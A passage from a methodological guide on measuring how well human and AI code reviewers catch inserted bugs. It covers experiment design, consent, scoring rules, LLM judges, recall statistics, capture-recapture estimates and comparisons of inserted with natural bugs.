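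Reviewers should have access to everything they would normally have, including the rest of the project. Yang and colleagues' AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on one company's private code than on open-source code, partly because more of the bugs there could not be found from the changed lines alone. Withholding the rest of the project would make such bugs impossible to confirm, and recall would depend on the missing files as much as on the reviewer. If reviewers can run code, the experimenter should record whether they do. Claude Opus 5 ran code in only about 10% of its steps.

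### Reviewing with a model's help

A deep learning-based review tool needs its own experiment because it can change where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 experienced developers review small programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers had inserted 48 issues into 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. They avoided bugs that crash the program, since participants could run the code and its tests. Most of the issues were problems such as duplicated code or inaccurate documentation. Only 22% of the issues in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs were functional defects.

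Each developer was assigned three programs to review, each under a different condition. In the first, they worked alone. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every inserted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told participants it was generated automatically, to imitate a perfect future tool.

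| | Alone | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Inserted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually all |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

ChatGPT's review helped people report more issues but not more of the inserted ones. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The inserted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that people found on their own averaged 1.8, and other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. The extra reports were therefore mostly minor, although the two raters agreed only modestly. The help didn't save time either. Reviews tended to take longer with it, presumably because people had to check the comments, but the differences were not statistically significant.

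ChatGPT's reviews listed 42% of the inserted issues on average, and the developers who used them found little more. Finding half of the remaining issues would have brought them to about 71%, but they tended to comment on the lines that ChatGPT had pointed out. As a group they covered 371 distinct lines, against 484 for people working alone. An experimenter therefore has to measure the recall of a person and a model together, because it can't be predicted from their separate scores.

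With 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review is compatible with anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding an issue. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, which would presumably list more of the serious issues.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the model's review only after the person has finished their own. In an experiment, this order also lets the experimenter compare the person's first review with their revised one to see what the model added. The revised review will also benefit from a second look at the code, so a control group should reread its own reviews without the model.

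### Who sees which version

A reviewer who sees both the faulty and the correct version of a function can find the bug by remembering what changed, so each reviewer should see only one version of each function.

Suppose there are 20 changes, each with a faulty and a correct version. Half of the reviewers see the faulty versions of changes 1 to 10 and the correct versions of 11 to 20, and the other half see the reverse. Everyone reviews ten faulty changes and ten correct ones, and both versions of each change get reviewed. The experimenter assigns people to the halves at random and shuffles the order of the changes for each person, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same changes. A language model can review both versions of a change, as long as each review starts in a new session with no stored memory of earlier ones.

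Dropouts can upset this balance. In Tufano and colleagues' study, 32 of the 40 developers who agreed to take part completed at least one review, and some programs ended up with more reviews under one condition than another. The researchers kept 72 of the 96 reviews, choosing them so that every condition covered the same programs equally often.

### Consent and clean-up

Reviewers in an experiment are research participants and need to consent before they start, but describing the bugs in advance will change how they read the code. Fregnan and colleagues explained the type of study and their handling of data on the first page and asked for consent there, without revealing the bugs or the two file orders. After the review, they showed participants the code again with both bugs marked and explained. On the last page, they disclosed the purpose of the study and asked separately for permission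 to publish the answers anonymously. If an experimenter has told participants something untrue, such as that a program wrote a review the researchers wrote themselves, the debriefing should correct it.

The people responsible for the code also have to agree to the experiment. Researchers caused a public dispute over the ethics of such experiments in 2021 because they had sent deliberately flawed patches to Linux kernel maintainers without their consent.

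The safest place for an experiment is an isolated copy of the project from which nobody can merge a change into the real one. Someone who isn't reviewing should keep the list of inserted bugs. If a team has agreed to have inserted bugs in its ordinary review queue, the system should refuse to merge any change that contains a bug on that list, even if reviewers approve it, because approved bugs are the most likely to end up in use.

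When the experiment ends, the experimenter deletes the faulty copies or restores the original lines, then reruns the recorded input on any code that stays in use to confirm that each bug is gone. Researchers who publish faulty programs for others to study should label them clearly so that nobody copies them as working code. Reviewers sometimes also report bugs that were already in the original project, and the experimenter should pass those on to its maintainers.

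## Scoring the reviews and calculating recall

Suppose a language model reviews 100 changes, each with one inserted bug, and a scorer reads its comments and decides that it caught 62. Its recall is 62%. A stricter scorer might have counted 45 and a more generous one 80, so a recall figure means little without the rule used to count catches. Researchers haven't agreed on a rule. Khan and colleagues cite a review of 112 earlier code review studies that found 457 different metrics.

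### Matching a comment to a bug

The `amount_due` function from earlier sections takes 10 off a member's basket of 100 or more. Suppose the inserted bug changes `total >= 100` to `total > 100`, so a member with a basket of exactly 100 gets no discount. The table shows how three matching rules would treat five possible comments. The last column assumes that a coding agent tries to repair the function guided only by that comment. The entries are judgements, not experimental results.

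| Comment | Attached to | Right place? | Names the cause? | Leads to a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This should be >=, since exactly 100 qualifies" | Discount line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Please double-check this condition" | Discount line | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| "Replace 100 with a named constant" | Discount line | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| "A member who spends exactly 100 pays 10 too much" | Last line | No | Only the effect | Very likely |
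| "Some totals look wrong" | Last line | No | No | Only if the agent finds the bug itself |

Location is the easiest thing to check because the experimenter recorded where they inserted the bug. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) has models report a file, line range, type and severity for each finding, in the same format as the answer key. But a scorer who checks only location would credit the request for a named constant and reject the comment about overcharging. If the bug is a deleted line, the reviewer has no line to point to.

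A reviewer who understands nothing can also score well if comments are judged only by their location. Suppose a change has 100 lines and a comment counts if it is within two lines of the bug. A comment on a random line then has about a 5% chance of counting, and a reviewer who leaves ten such comments would get credit for about 40% of the bugs ($1 - 0.95^{10}$).

Comparing the descriptions as well removes many of these lucky hits. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts, and matched findings to errors by location and shared keywords. Each finding could match only one error, and each error counted only once per review, even if several comments described it.

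Keywords are still a poor guide to a comment's meaning. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that looked inside the first row of a keyboard layout before checking that the row was a list. A human reviewer and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, both pointed this out. Their comments scored 0 out of 100 for similarity on a standard measure of shared phrases and 55 on a measure designed to capture meaning.

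A judge who reads both the review comment and the record of the bug can tell when they describe the same bug in different words. OpenAI's contractors did this when they rated critique-bug inclusion, and many researchers now use a language model as the judge. Yang and colleagues take the majority vote of three judge models from different companies, partly because a judge may favour models from its own family. On 40 reviews that the researchers labelled themselves, the panel agreed almost perfectly with their labels (a kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

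In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score the same comments from nine AI reviewers on changes that contained 174 known bugs. The judges generally agreed on which reviewer did better but not on how well each did. For eight of the nine reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 credited fewer known bugs than the other two judges. Experimenters who compare two reviewers should therefore use the same judge for both. Three expert developers also labelled 60 of the reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched their majority on 71.7% of these, while the experts' agreement with one another ranged from 0.48 to 0.75 between pairs.

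Inserted bugs make judging easier because the experimenter can give the judge the original line, the altered line, and an input that exposes the difference. In *BuggyMLE*, the judge assesses repairs rather than review comments. It receives the correct, faulty and repaired code, along with a record of which inserted edits changed the program's results.

It is still worth checking some of the judge's decisions by hand. Suppose the check shows that the judge credits 90% of the bugs a reviewer really caught and 5% of those it missed. If true recall is $R$, the judge will credit a share of $0.90R + 0.05(1 - R)$. Setting this equal to the observed 62% gives

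$$R = \frac{0.62 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} \approx 0.67$$

In that case the judge has understated recall by about five points.

### Testing whether a comment leads to a repair

Zhang and colleagues score a review by what a programmer could do with it. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, works in four steps:

1. Take a comment that a human reviewer left on a real change. Have a model write a test that fails on the reviewed code and passes on the version that addressed the comment.
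2. Give the human comment to a coding agent. Drop the case if the agent can't revise the code so that the test passes.
3. Have the review tool under test comment on the same change.
4. Give the tool's comments to the same coding agent, then run the test on the revised code. The tool gets credit if the test passes.

The second step removed about half of the remaining comments, leaving 234 from 184 changes. Because of this step, a later failure is more likely to come from the review than from the agent, and human reviewers automatically score 100%.

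The four tools that Zhang and colleagues tested passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests, and together they passed 41.5%. These figures measure agreement with human reviewers, not recall on bugs. Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code and check what it does. The other 192 inspect its text or structure, which can penalise a correct diagnosis. In one change, a reviewer objected to a 200-character limit on a database field and wanted a field type with no limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also objected but suggested raising the limit to 400. The test required the type with no limit, so Claude Code got no credit. On the 42 tests that run the code, Claude Code and Codex each passed 38.1%, although Claude Code wrote about four times as many comments as Codex.

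The method suits inserted bugs because the input that proves the bug is already a test that runs the code. The experimenter should also give the agent the faulty code without any review. If it repairs 15 of the 100 bugs unaided, the reviewer can't be credited with those 15 repairs.

### Why a "buggy" verdict is not enough

A reviewer who answers only "correct" or "buggy" is easy to score, but the answer doesn't show what the reviewer noticed. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five language models short Python programs, each with a description of what it should do. Each problem had a correct program and a buggy one. Each bug had a type, such as a wrong operator or a missing step, and a symptom, such as wrong output or a crash. The most detailed of the three prompts required the model to give a verdict, explain it and propose a fix.

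With that prompt, GPT-4o labeled every buggy program in HumanEval as buggy. Its explanations matched the recorded symptom in 98.2% of cases but the type of bug in only 59.1%. Recall would be 100% if a verdict of "buggy" alone counted as a catch, and 59% if the reviewer also had to identify the type.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how many bugs GPT-4o understood. It could match the symptom just by writing "this returns the wrong answer", which is true of most bugs in short functions.

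Requiring a match with the type label can be too strict. One program was supposed to count the digits in a number, but its loop stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model quoted the faulty condition and explained that the loop should continue to 0. A programmer could have fixed the bug from that explanation, but the scorer still recorded a mismatch because the model described the fault as missing logic and the bug was labeled as a wrong value. The scorer was also GPT-4o, so it graded its own answers as well as those of the other models.

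A fairer test is whether someone who read only the comment would know what to change and why. The comment about the digit-counting loop would pass, and "some totals look wrong" would fail.

### Recall among the first k comments

Recall@$k$ counts only a reviewer's $k$ highest-ranked comments, since a programmer may not read a long review to the end. Suppose the model that caught 62 of the 100 bugs named 40 of them in its first comment, 52 in its first three comments and 58 in its first five. Its recall@1 is 40%, recall@3 is 52% and recall@5 is 58%. The ranking has to come from the reviewer, usually by severity. If a tool lists its comments in file order, recall@5 depends partly on where the bug is in the code.

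Adding comments to a review can't lower its recall, because an extra comment may name the bug but can't undo an earlier catch. Raising $k$ helps only reviewers who write more comments than the lower limit allowed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about two findings on one half of Yang and colleagues' public benchmark, and its recall rose only from 58.7% at $k = 3$ to 59.3% at $k = 10$.

Longer reviews usually contain more comments that waste the reader's time. In *CR-Bench*, an earlier version of their benchmark, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) prompted models to look again for bugs they had missed. This raised GPT-5.2's recall from 27.0% to 32.8% but cut its share of useful comments from 83.6% to 66.1%. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, recall rose from 18.4% to 27.6%, and the useful share fell from 74.3% to 47.7%. In the later version, however, a second look raised both measures for all four models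 tested. The earlier study used one judge model and the later one used three, so differences in scoring may explain some of the contradiction.

Plain recall also counts every bug equally. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* gives a critical finding a weight of 4, a high-severity one 2, a medium one 1 and a low one 0.5. Suppose the 100 inserted bugs include 10 critical, 20 high, 50 medium and 20 low, and the model catches 9, 16, 30 and 7 of them. Weighted recall is 101.5 out of 140, or 72.5%, compared with 62% unweighted. Because the weights are a matter of judgment, it is best to report recall for each severity as well.

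### False alarms and unmatched comments

Suppose the same model reviews the correct versions of the 100 changes in separate sessions and reports nonexistent bugs in 24 of them. Its false alarm rate on clean changes is 24%, and the experimenter should report this together with the 62%.

Jin and Chen's results show that testing a reviewer only on buggy code can be misleading. When they asked GPT-4o only for a verdict, it rejected 97.6% of the buggy HumanEval programs and 26.2% of the correct ones. When they also asked for an explanation, it rejected 100% of the buggy programs and 58.5% of the correct ones. With only the buggy programs, asking for an explanation would have seemed to make GPT-4o a better reviewer.

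Reviews of the correct versions can also reveal lucky catches. If the model writes "this comparison may be off by one" whether the line contains `>` or `>=`, its comment on the faulty version is weak evidence that it detected the bug.

Comments on the faulty versions that match no inserted bug need checking too. Suppose the model made 180 comments on them:

- 62 describe the inserted bugs.
- 50 are suggestions about matters such as naming, and don't claim that anything is broken.
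- 68 claim a bug that nobody inserted.

If the scorer treats all 68 as false alarms, precision is 62 out of 130, or 48%. But if investigation shows that 31 of them describe natural bugs in the original code, precision is 93 out of 130, or 72%.

Studies differ in how they score comments that match no planted error. Song counts them all as false positives, even when they are correct. Pereira and colleagues put the correct ones in a separate category of valid suggestions. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of 92 comments from their four tools and judged 77 of them useful, although the tools had failed most of the tests.

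A scorer can settle many unmatched comments by running code. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, Jin and Chen run the original and the fixed program on the available tests and some extra ones. If both pass and behave identically, the rejection was a false alarm. If only the fixed program passes, the bug was real. With the detailed prompt, this check cut the share of correct HumanEval programs that GPT-4o rejected from 70.7% to 23.2%, but let through 1.8% of the buggy ones. It worked less well where the tests were shallow, so a person should examine any comment that the tests can't settle.

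The 31 natural bugs count towards precision but not recall. Adding them to the answer key would raise recall to 93 out of 131, or 71%, but only because the key would include the natural bugs this reviewer found and none that it missed.

### How precise the 62% is

Another 100 bugs of the same kind would probably not have produced exactly 62 catches. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying recall. If $\hat{p}$ is the measured recall and $n$ is the number of bugs, the interval is

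$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ gives 95% confidence. With $\hat{p} = 0.62$ and $n = 100$, the centre is 0.616 and the margin is 0.093, so recall is probably between 52% and 71%.

The simpler formula, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives nearly the same result here but is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For example, Yang and colleagues checked 40 of their benchmark's bugs and judged 37 (92.5%) valid. The simpler formula would give an impossible range of 84% to 101%. They report a Wilson interval of 80.1% to 97.4%.

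The simple formula is still useful for planning. For a margin of $d$, an experimenter needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

bugs. The margin is widest when recall is 50%, so using $p = 0.5$ is the cautious choice. For a margin of 5 points, this gives 384.2, or 385 bugs. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take about 1,537.

These calculations assume that the bugs are independent, but bugs in the same file usually aren't. Suppose the 100 bugs are in 20 files, five in each, and the outcomes within a file have a correlation of 0.3. The bugs then provide about as much information as 45 independent ones, by the formula given earlier for groups of similar mutants, and the interval widens to between 47% and 75%.

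The same thing happens when a few people review many bugs each. If ten people each review ten faulty changes, one careless person can lower ten results at once. Experimenters can allow for this with a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw whole files, or whole reviewers, at random with replacement, recalculate recall each time, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Pereira and colleagues resampled 1,000 times, keeping all the comments on a change together.

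Running a model several times on the same bugs doesn't increase the number of bugs in the sample. Song ran three reviews of each of the 30 items under every condition, then averaged the three runs for each item and based the statistical tests on 30 results rather than 90.

Song excluded 14 sessions that had crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output. The original scoring had treated them as reviews that found nothing, which lowers recall for reasons unrelated to skill. Eight of the 14 came from one condition, so how they were handled could have affected the comparison between conditions. Song also reported the main results with these sessions scored as zero.

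### Comparing two reviewers

Suppose a second model reviews the same 100 faulty changes and catches 70. Whether that is convincingly better than the first model's 62 depends on which bugs each model caught. The table shows two ways these totals could arise.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both caught the bug | 54 | 60 |
| Only the first model caught it | 8 | 2 |
| Only the second model caught it | 16 | 10 |
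| Neither caught it | 22 | 28 |
| p-value | 0.15 | 0.04 |

McNemar's test uses only the bugs that one reviewer caught and the other missed, because bugs that both caught or both missed provide no evidence about which reviewer is better. If the two reviewers were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. In case A, the 24 disagreements split 8 to 16, and a split at least that uneven would then happen about 15% of the time. In case B, the 12 disagreements split 2 to 10, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

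When there are many disagreements, it is easier to use an approximation. If $b$ and $c$ are the two counts of disagreements, the experimenter calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

and treats a value above 3.84 as significant at the usual 5% level. Case A gives 2.67 and case B gives 5.33.

McNemar's test also assumes independent bugs. If several share a file, the experimenter can randomly swap the two reviewers' results for whole files, repeat this many times, and see how often the gap in recall is at least as large as the one observed. Pereira and colleagues ran a similar test on single changes to see whether a second look improved recall. GPT-5.2's recall rose by 2.9 to 5.7 points on the 174 bugs, depending on the judge, but no gain was statistically significant.

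### Estimating how many natural bugs remain

Software engineers usually credit error seeding, the 1970s method for estimating how many natural bugs remain, to Harlan Mills, who worked at IBM. It assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of natural bugs as of inserted ones. If there are $S$ inserted bugs and the reviewer catches $s$ of them, and the reviewer also finds $n$ of the $N$ natural bugs, then

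$$\frac{n}{N} = \frac{s}{S} \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{n}{s/S}$$

The model in the running example caught 62 of the 100 inserted bugs and found 31 natural ones. The estimated total is 50 natural bugs (31 / 0.62), of which the model missed 19.

The uncertainty in recall carries over to the estimated total, which ranges from about 44 to 59 across the Wilson interval. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the number of natural bugs the model found also depends partly on chance.

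Assuming equal recall can cause a much bigger error. If the model's recall on natural bugs is really 40%, the total is 31 / 0.40, or about 78, and the model missed about 47 of them, more than twice the estimate of 19. Inserting more bugs would narrow the Wilson interval but would not correct this error.

A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate the total without inserted bugs. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biologists who estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see what share of a new catch has marks. In code review, the bugs that the first reviewer found play the part of the marked animals. If the reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ natural bugs, and $m$ of these are the same, the first reviewer has found a share $m / n_2$ of the second reviewer's bugs. Treating that share as the first reviewer's recall gives

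$$N = \frac{n_1}{m / n_2} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose there are 78 natural bugs, the first model finds 31 and a second reviewer finds 30. If 12 bugs are on both lists, the estimated total is 31 × 30 / 12, or about 78, which is correct.

But the method assumes that the reviewers find bugs independently, so the second reviewer is no more likely to find a bug that the first one found than any other bug. In practice, both will tend to find the obvious bugs and miss the obscure ones. If that raises the overlap to 18 bugs, the estimate falls to about 52. This is close to the 50 that error seeding gave, so the two estimates would appear to confirm each other even though both are far too low.

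A benchmark with a known number of bugs shows how far off a capture-recapture estimate can be. Yang and colleagues' public benchmark has 1,000 bugs, of which human reviewers had caught 500. Claude Opus 5 named 398 of those 500 and 719 of all 1,000. From these counts, capture-recapture would estimate a total of about 903 bugs, which is about 10% too low.

Two reviews by the same model are likely to overlap more than two independent reviews would. Song reports that two separate reviews by one model together found 42.7% of the planted errors, and that 52.2% of the errors found by either review were found by both. If these two averages describe the same pairs of reviews, capture-recapture would give an estimate of about 71 planted errors, less than half of the actual 150.

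*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested the available versions of the method on data from real inspections and found that their accuracy also depended strongly on the number of inspectors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* notes that few studies had compared the method's predictions with the actual number of defects left in real software documents and code. A critique on DevelopSense, a software-testing site, objects that the estimate also treats all problems as equally important, when one remaining bug may matter more than all the others.

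Because the number of inserted bugs is known, an experimenter can use them to check the independence assumption before relying on it. If the assumption holds, the two reviewers' catches among the 100 inserted bugs should give an estimate close to 100. In case A above, the two models caught 62 and 70 inserted bugs, with 54 in common, so the estimate is 62 × 70 / 54, or about 80. An estimate of the number of natural bugs based on the same two models' catches would probably be too low as well.

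## How inserted bugs compare with natural ones

Error seeding assumes that a reviewer catches the same share of natural bugs as of inserted ones. Inserted bugs can match natural ones in how they look, how they make a program misbehave, or how hard they are to catch, and a match in one doesn't guarantee a match in the others. For example, changing a discount from 10 to 11 looks like an ordinary slip, but a reviewer who has the pricing rules will catch it more easily than a natural bug that depends on code in two files.

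### Can experienced programmers tell them apart?

For *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), researchers had language models insert bugs into correct solutions to programming problems. They kept the bugs that made the programs fail their tests and combined up to four in one program. They mixed 100 of these programs with 100 from DebugBench, an older collection of buggy programs, matching the two groups by number of bugs and type of problem. Programmers with more than five years' Python experience saw each task and its buggy program, and guessed whether the bugs were natural or inserted by a model.

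Experts correctly told inserted bugs from natural ones 55.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time (p = 0.179), so the researchers found no evidence that experts can reliably tell the two kinds apart.

The test leaves room for some telltale bugs. Suppose the judges recognise a share $t$ of the bugs for certain and guess on the rest. Their accuracy is then

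$$t + \frac{1 - t}{2} = \frac{1 + t}{2}$$

An accuracy of 55.0% corresponds to a $t$ of 10%. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from 48.1% to 61.7%. Its upper end corresponds to a $t$ of 23%, so the result is consistent with the judges having recognised nearly a quarter of the bugs.

A bigger problem is that the DebugBench bugs, which the researchers treat as natural in this test, may be synthetic. In one passage the researchers say that the bugs come from real fixes, but in the same appendix they call DebugBench a "human-validated synthetic debugging benchmark". If the bugs are synthetic, the judges were comparing two kinds of artificial bug, and a score near 50% doesn't show that either kind looks natural. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their natural bugs from the history of the same projects, but their judges were language models.

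Another approach is to rate each bug separately. For *BuggyMLE*, an agent inserted bugs into machine-learning projects, and a language model rated their realism from 1 to 5, giving nearly half of them a 4 or 5. A human expert read 30 of the bugs, chosen at random, and considered 27 plausible in code that a company might run. The Wilson interval for that share is 74% to 97%, but the judgements are only one person's. "Plausible" is a lenient standard, because an expert can accept that somebody might make a mistake without thinking it common. The engineers in the SWE-at-Scale study had the harder task of choosing which of two bugs they would be more likely to meet at work, and they slightly favoured the synthetic ones.

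Selecting bugs for realism can make the set harder. In *BuggyMLE*, every model that was checked bug by bug had its lowest repair rate on the bugs rated 4 or 5 for realism. These were typically poor modelling choices, such as discarding too many of the negative examples in the training data. Such choices lower the score on one particular dataset, but a reader cannot point to an error in the code. An experimenter who kept only the most realistic bugs from this set would be asking reviewers to find faults that they could not confirm by reading the code.

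### Do the same tests catch both?

Two bugs can look alike but behave differently, so software engineers compare their behaviour by running tests. They call a natural bug "coupled" to a mutant if the tests that catch the mutant also catch the natural bug.

If a programmer forgets to subtract the coupon in the `amount_due` function from earlier sections, a mutant that adds the coupon is a good stand-in for that bug, because any test with a coupon and a non-empty basket catches both.

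The five inputs in the earlier table of mutants together expose all six, but none of them exposes the natural bug described earlier, in which the programmer subtracts the coupon before checking for the discount. To catch that bug, a test needs a member whose coupon takes the basket below the threshold. A set of tests could therefore have a mutation score of 100% on those six mutants and still miss a mistake that a real programmer might make.

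Researchers have debated since at least 2005 whether mutants can stand in for real faults, mostly to learn whether tests with a high mutation score will catch real bugs. In the comparison of SMART with LLMorpheus described earlier, Wang and colleagues instead checked whether tests that expose a real bug also expose the mutants.

Coupling is weaker evidence about code review than about testing. A function that adds a coupon's value instead of subtracting it fails the same tests as one that ignores the coupon. But a reviewer can see the wrong sign on one line, whereas noticing the omission requires realising that no line uses the coupon.

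Rule-based mutants also leave out some kinds of mistake entirely. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* compares the standard operators of two mutation tools, PIT for Java and mutmut for Python, with the list of 23 kinds of bug that guides its own generator. The operators could produce 10 of them. The 13 they could not produce include calling a function that a library doesn't offer, leaving out a check, changing a list while looping over it, and Python's shared default value, where a function that should start with an empty list on each call keeps adding to the same one. The researchers chose the list themselves, so 10 out of 23 is not an estimate of how many natural bugs the operators can imitate.

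Bugs also differ in whether a program's own checks reveal them. In one *BuggyMLE* example, the code shifts the labels by one position. The score printed during development stays at 0.953, but the score on the final test data falls to 0.017. Every model repaired these silent bugs less often than bugs that lowered the printed score. A natural bug that reaches a reviewer has usually passed its author's checks, so a set of inserted bugs is likely to be too easy if any run would reveal most of them.

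### The same 42 circuits with both kinds of bug

To learn whether inserted bugs are harder or easier to catch than natural ones, an experimenter should keep the surrounding code the same. Mahmud did this for circuit designs. RTLReviewBench's main set has 114 pairs of correct and faulty designs. In 97, the fault is a mistake that Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open coding models, made when writing the circuit from its specification. Engineers inserted the other 17 faults by hand.

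For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant of the same correct version, made by changing one operator or value. Twelve models reviewed the mutant, the correct version and the faulty design that Qwen had written. They saw one design at a time, with its specification, and could not run a simulation. They answered "correct" or "buggy", or abstained, and gave a short reason.

The table shows how many of the 42 designs each model got wrong. The correct designs have two columns because the models reviewed the same ones in both halves of the experiment.

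| Model | Natural bugs missed | Mutants missed | Correct designs rejected (natural half) | Correct designs rejected (mutant half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
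| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 1 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| All twelve (of 504) | 28 (5.6%) | 9 (1.8%) | 111 (22.0%) | 104 (20.6%) |

The models caught 94.4% of natural bugs and 98.2% of mutants, so they missed natural bugs about three times as often. Mahmud suggests that a mutant is easier to spot because it changes one visible symbol, whereas Qwen's mistakes are part of code that it generated to look right.

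How often the models missed a bug also depended on the type of mutant. In the full set of 50 mutants, which includes these 42, they missed the bug in 10 of 600 reviews. Six of those misses came from one mutation operator, which swaps the two outcomes of a conditional expression, so that the circuit outputs A when it should output B. The models missed these bugs in 5.0% of reviews, about as often as they missed natural bugs. They caught all 11 mutants made by swapping logical operators in every review. The gap between inserted and natural bugs would have been smaller in a set with more swapped outcomes.

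The size of the gap is also uncertain because the 504 reviews cover only 42 designs, and several models may have missed the same one. Mahmud's significance test (p < 0.001) treats the reviews as independent. If outcomes on the same design had a correlation of 0.3, the formula for grouped mutants would reduce the 504 reviews to the equivalent of about 117 independent ones.

The rejections of correct designs indicate roughly how much the results vary by chance. Mahmud set the models to give their most likely answer each time, yet 11 of the 12 rejected a different number of correct designs in the two halves, by up to three. For most models, the difference in missed bugs is no larger than that. The pooled difference is more convincing, since the models missed 19 more natural bugs than inserted ones, while the rejections differed by 7. Llama 3.3 70B missed 9 of the 28 natural bugs that were missed.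 Without it, the totals are 19 natural and 5 inserted bugs missed out of 462, so the pattern doesn't depend on Llama.

A verdict of "buggy" counted as a catch even if the explanation was wrong. Mahmud checked the explanations for all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts on the main set's 114 faulty designs, using two judge models, a third to settle disagreements, and a person who read every explanation the judges labelled false. About 94% of the explanations named the real fault. Requiring a correct explanation would lower the twelve models' combined recall on the main set from about 96% to 90%. Llama's recall would drop much more, since it labelled 74% of the faulty designs buggy but explained only 41% correctly. Mahmud didn't report the same check for the mutants, so it is unclear whether requiring correct explanations would widen or narrow the gap between the two kinds.

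A language model made all 42 of the natural bugs, and each design is a single module of at most 134 lines. The results are good evidence that simple mutants are somewhat easier to catch than a language model's mistakes in small circuits, but people's mistakes may differ.

Other comparisons give conflicting results. The fuzzers in Bundt and colleagues' study found most of the injected bugs and none of the natural ones, while OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs that were harder to catch than the natural bugs in the other test set. The difficulty of inserted bugs depends on how the experimenter creates them, and the difficulty of natural bugs in any collection is limited by the process that found them. It therefore makes little sense to ask which kind is harder in general.

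### A 92% fall that probably isn't one

*Bigger Isn't Always Better*, a comparison of five models by researchers working on the automated code review product VibeOps, reports a much larger gap between synthetic and real bugs. The researchers used 13 mutation operators to insert bugs into eight code templates, making 100 small synthetic changes. They also collected 50 real changes that had fixed bugs in eight well-known open-source projects.

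Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the synthetic changes and 0.066 on the real ones, a fall of 92%. The other four models' scores fell by between 94% and 99%. The researchers conclude that synthetic benchmarks can overstate what models can do by a factor of about 12.

The main reason to doubt this figure is that the models may have been reviewing repaired code. The researchers collected merged changes with bug-related labels and treated the lines each change removed or altered as the location of the bug. They don't describe reversing the changes before giving them to the models. If they didn't, the new code no longer contained the bug, and the scorer would have counted a correct approval as a missed bug.

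The answer key for the real changes also looks too long. Haiku matched 92 entries and missed 244 across the real and synthetic changes, about 336 in total. If each synthetic change has one entry, the 50 real changes have about 236 between them, or nearly five each. Few bug fixes repair five separate bugs, so the key probably counts every altered block as a bug. The researchers acknowledge that they extracted the entries automatically and that some may be refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Haiku wrote about two comments per real change, so even if every comment had matched a different entry, its recall on these changes could not have been much above 42%.

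The median synthetic change was 5 lines long and the median real one 117, and the researchers attribute most of the fall to this difference in size. Haiku's F1 was 0.657 on changes under 10 lines and 0.043 on those over 150. But the study included only real changes of at least 20 lines, and no synthetic change had more than 40. Every change above 50 lines was therefore real and every change below 10 was synthetic, so the data can't separate the effect of size from that of being real. The 0.657 is also hard to reconcile with the 0.847 reported for the whole synthetic set, because 92 of the 100 synthetic changes were under 10 lines.

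Haiku did much better on an outside benchmark of 50 real changes with 136 comments that people had selected as correct. Its precision was 32.6%, its recall 41.2% and its F1 0.364, more than five times its score on the project's own real changes. The outside benchmark has a different judge and different projects, so 0.364 can't be compared directly with 0.847 either. But this result does show that real changes alone don't reduce the model's score to almost nothing.

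To properly compare how often reviewers catch natural and inserted bugs, an experimenter would show them the change that introduced each natural bug, and put the inserted bugs into changes of similar size in the same projects.

### Benchmarks of historical bugs

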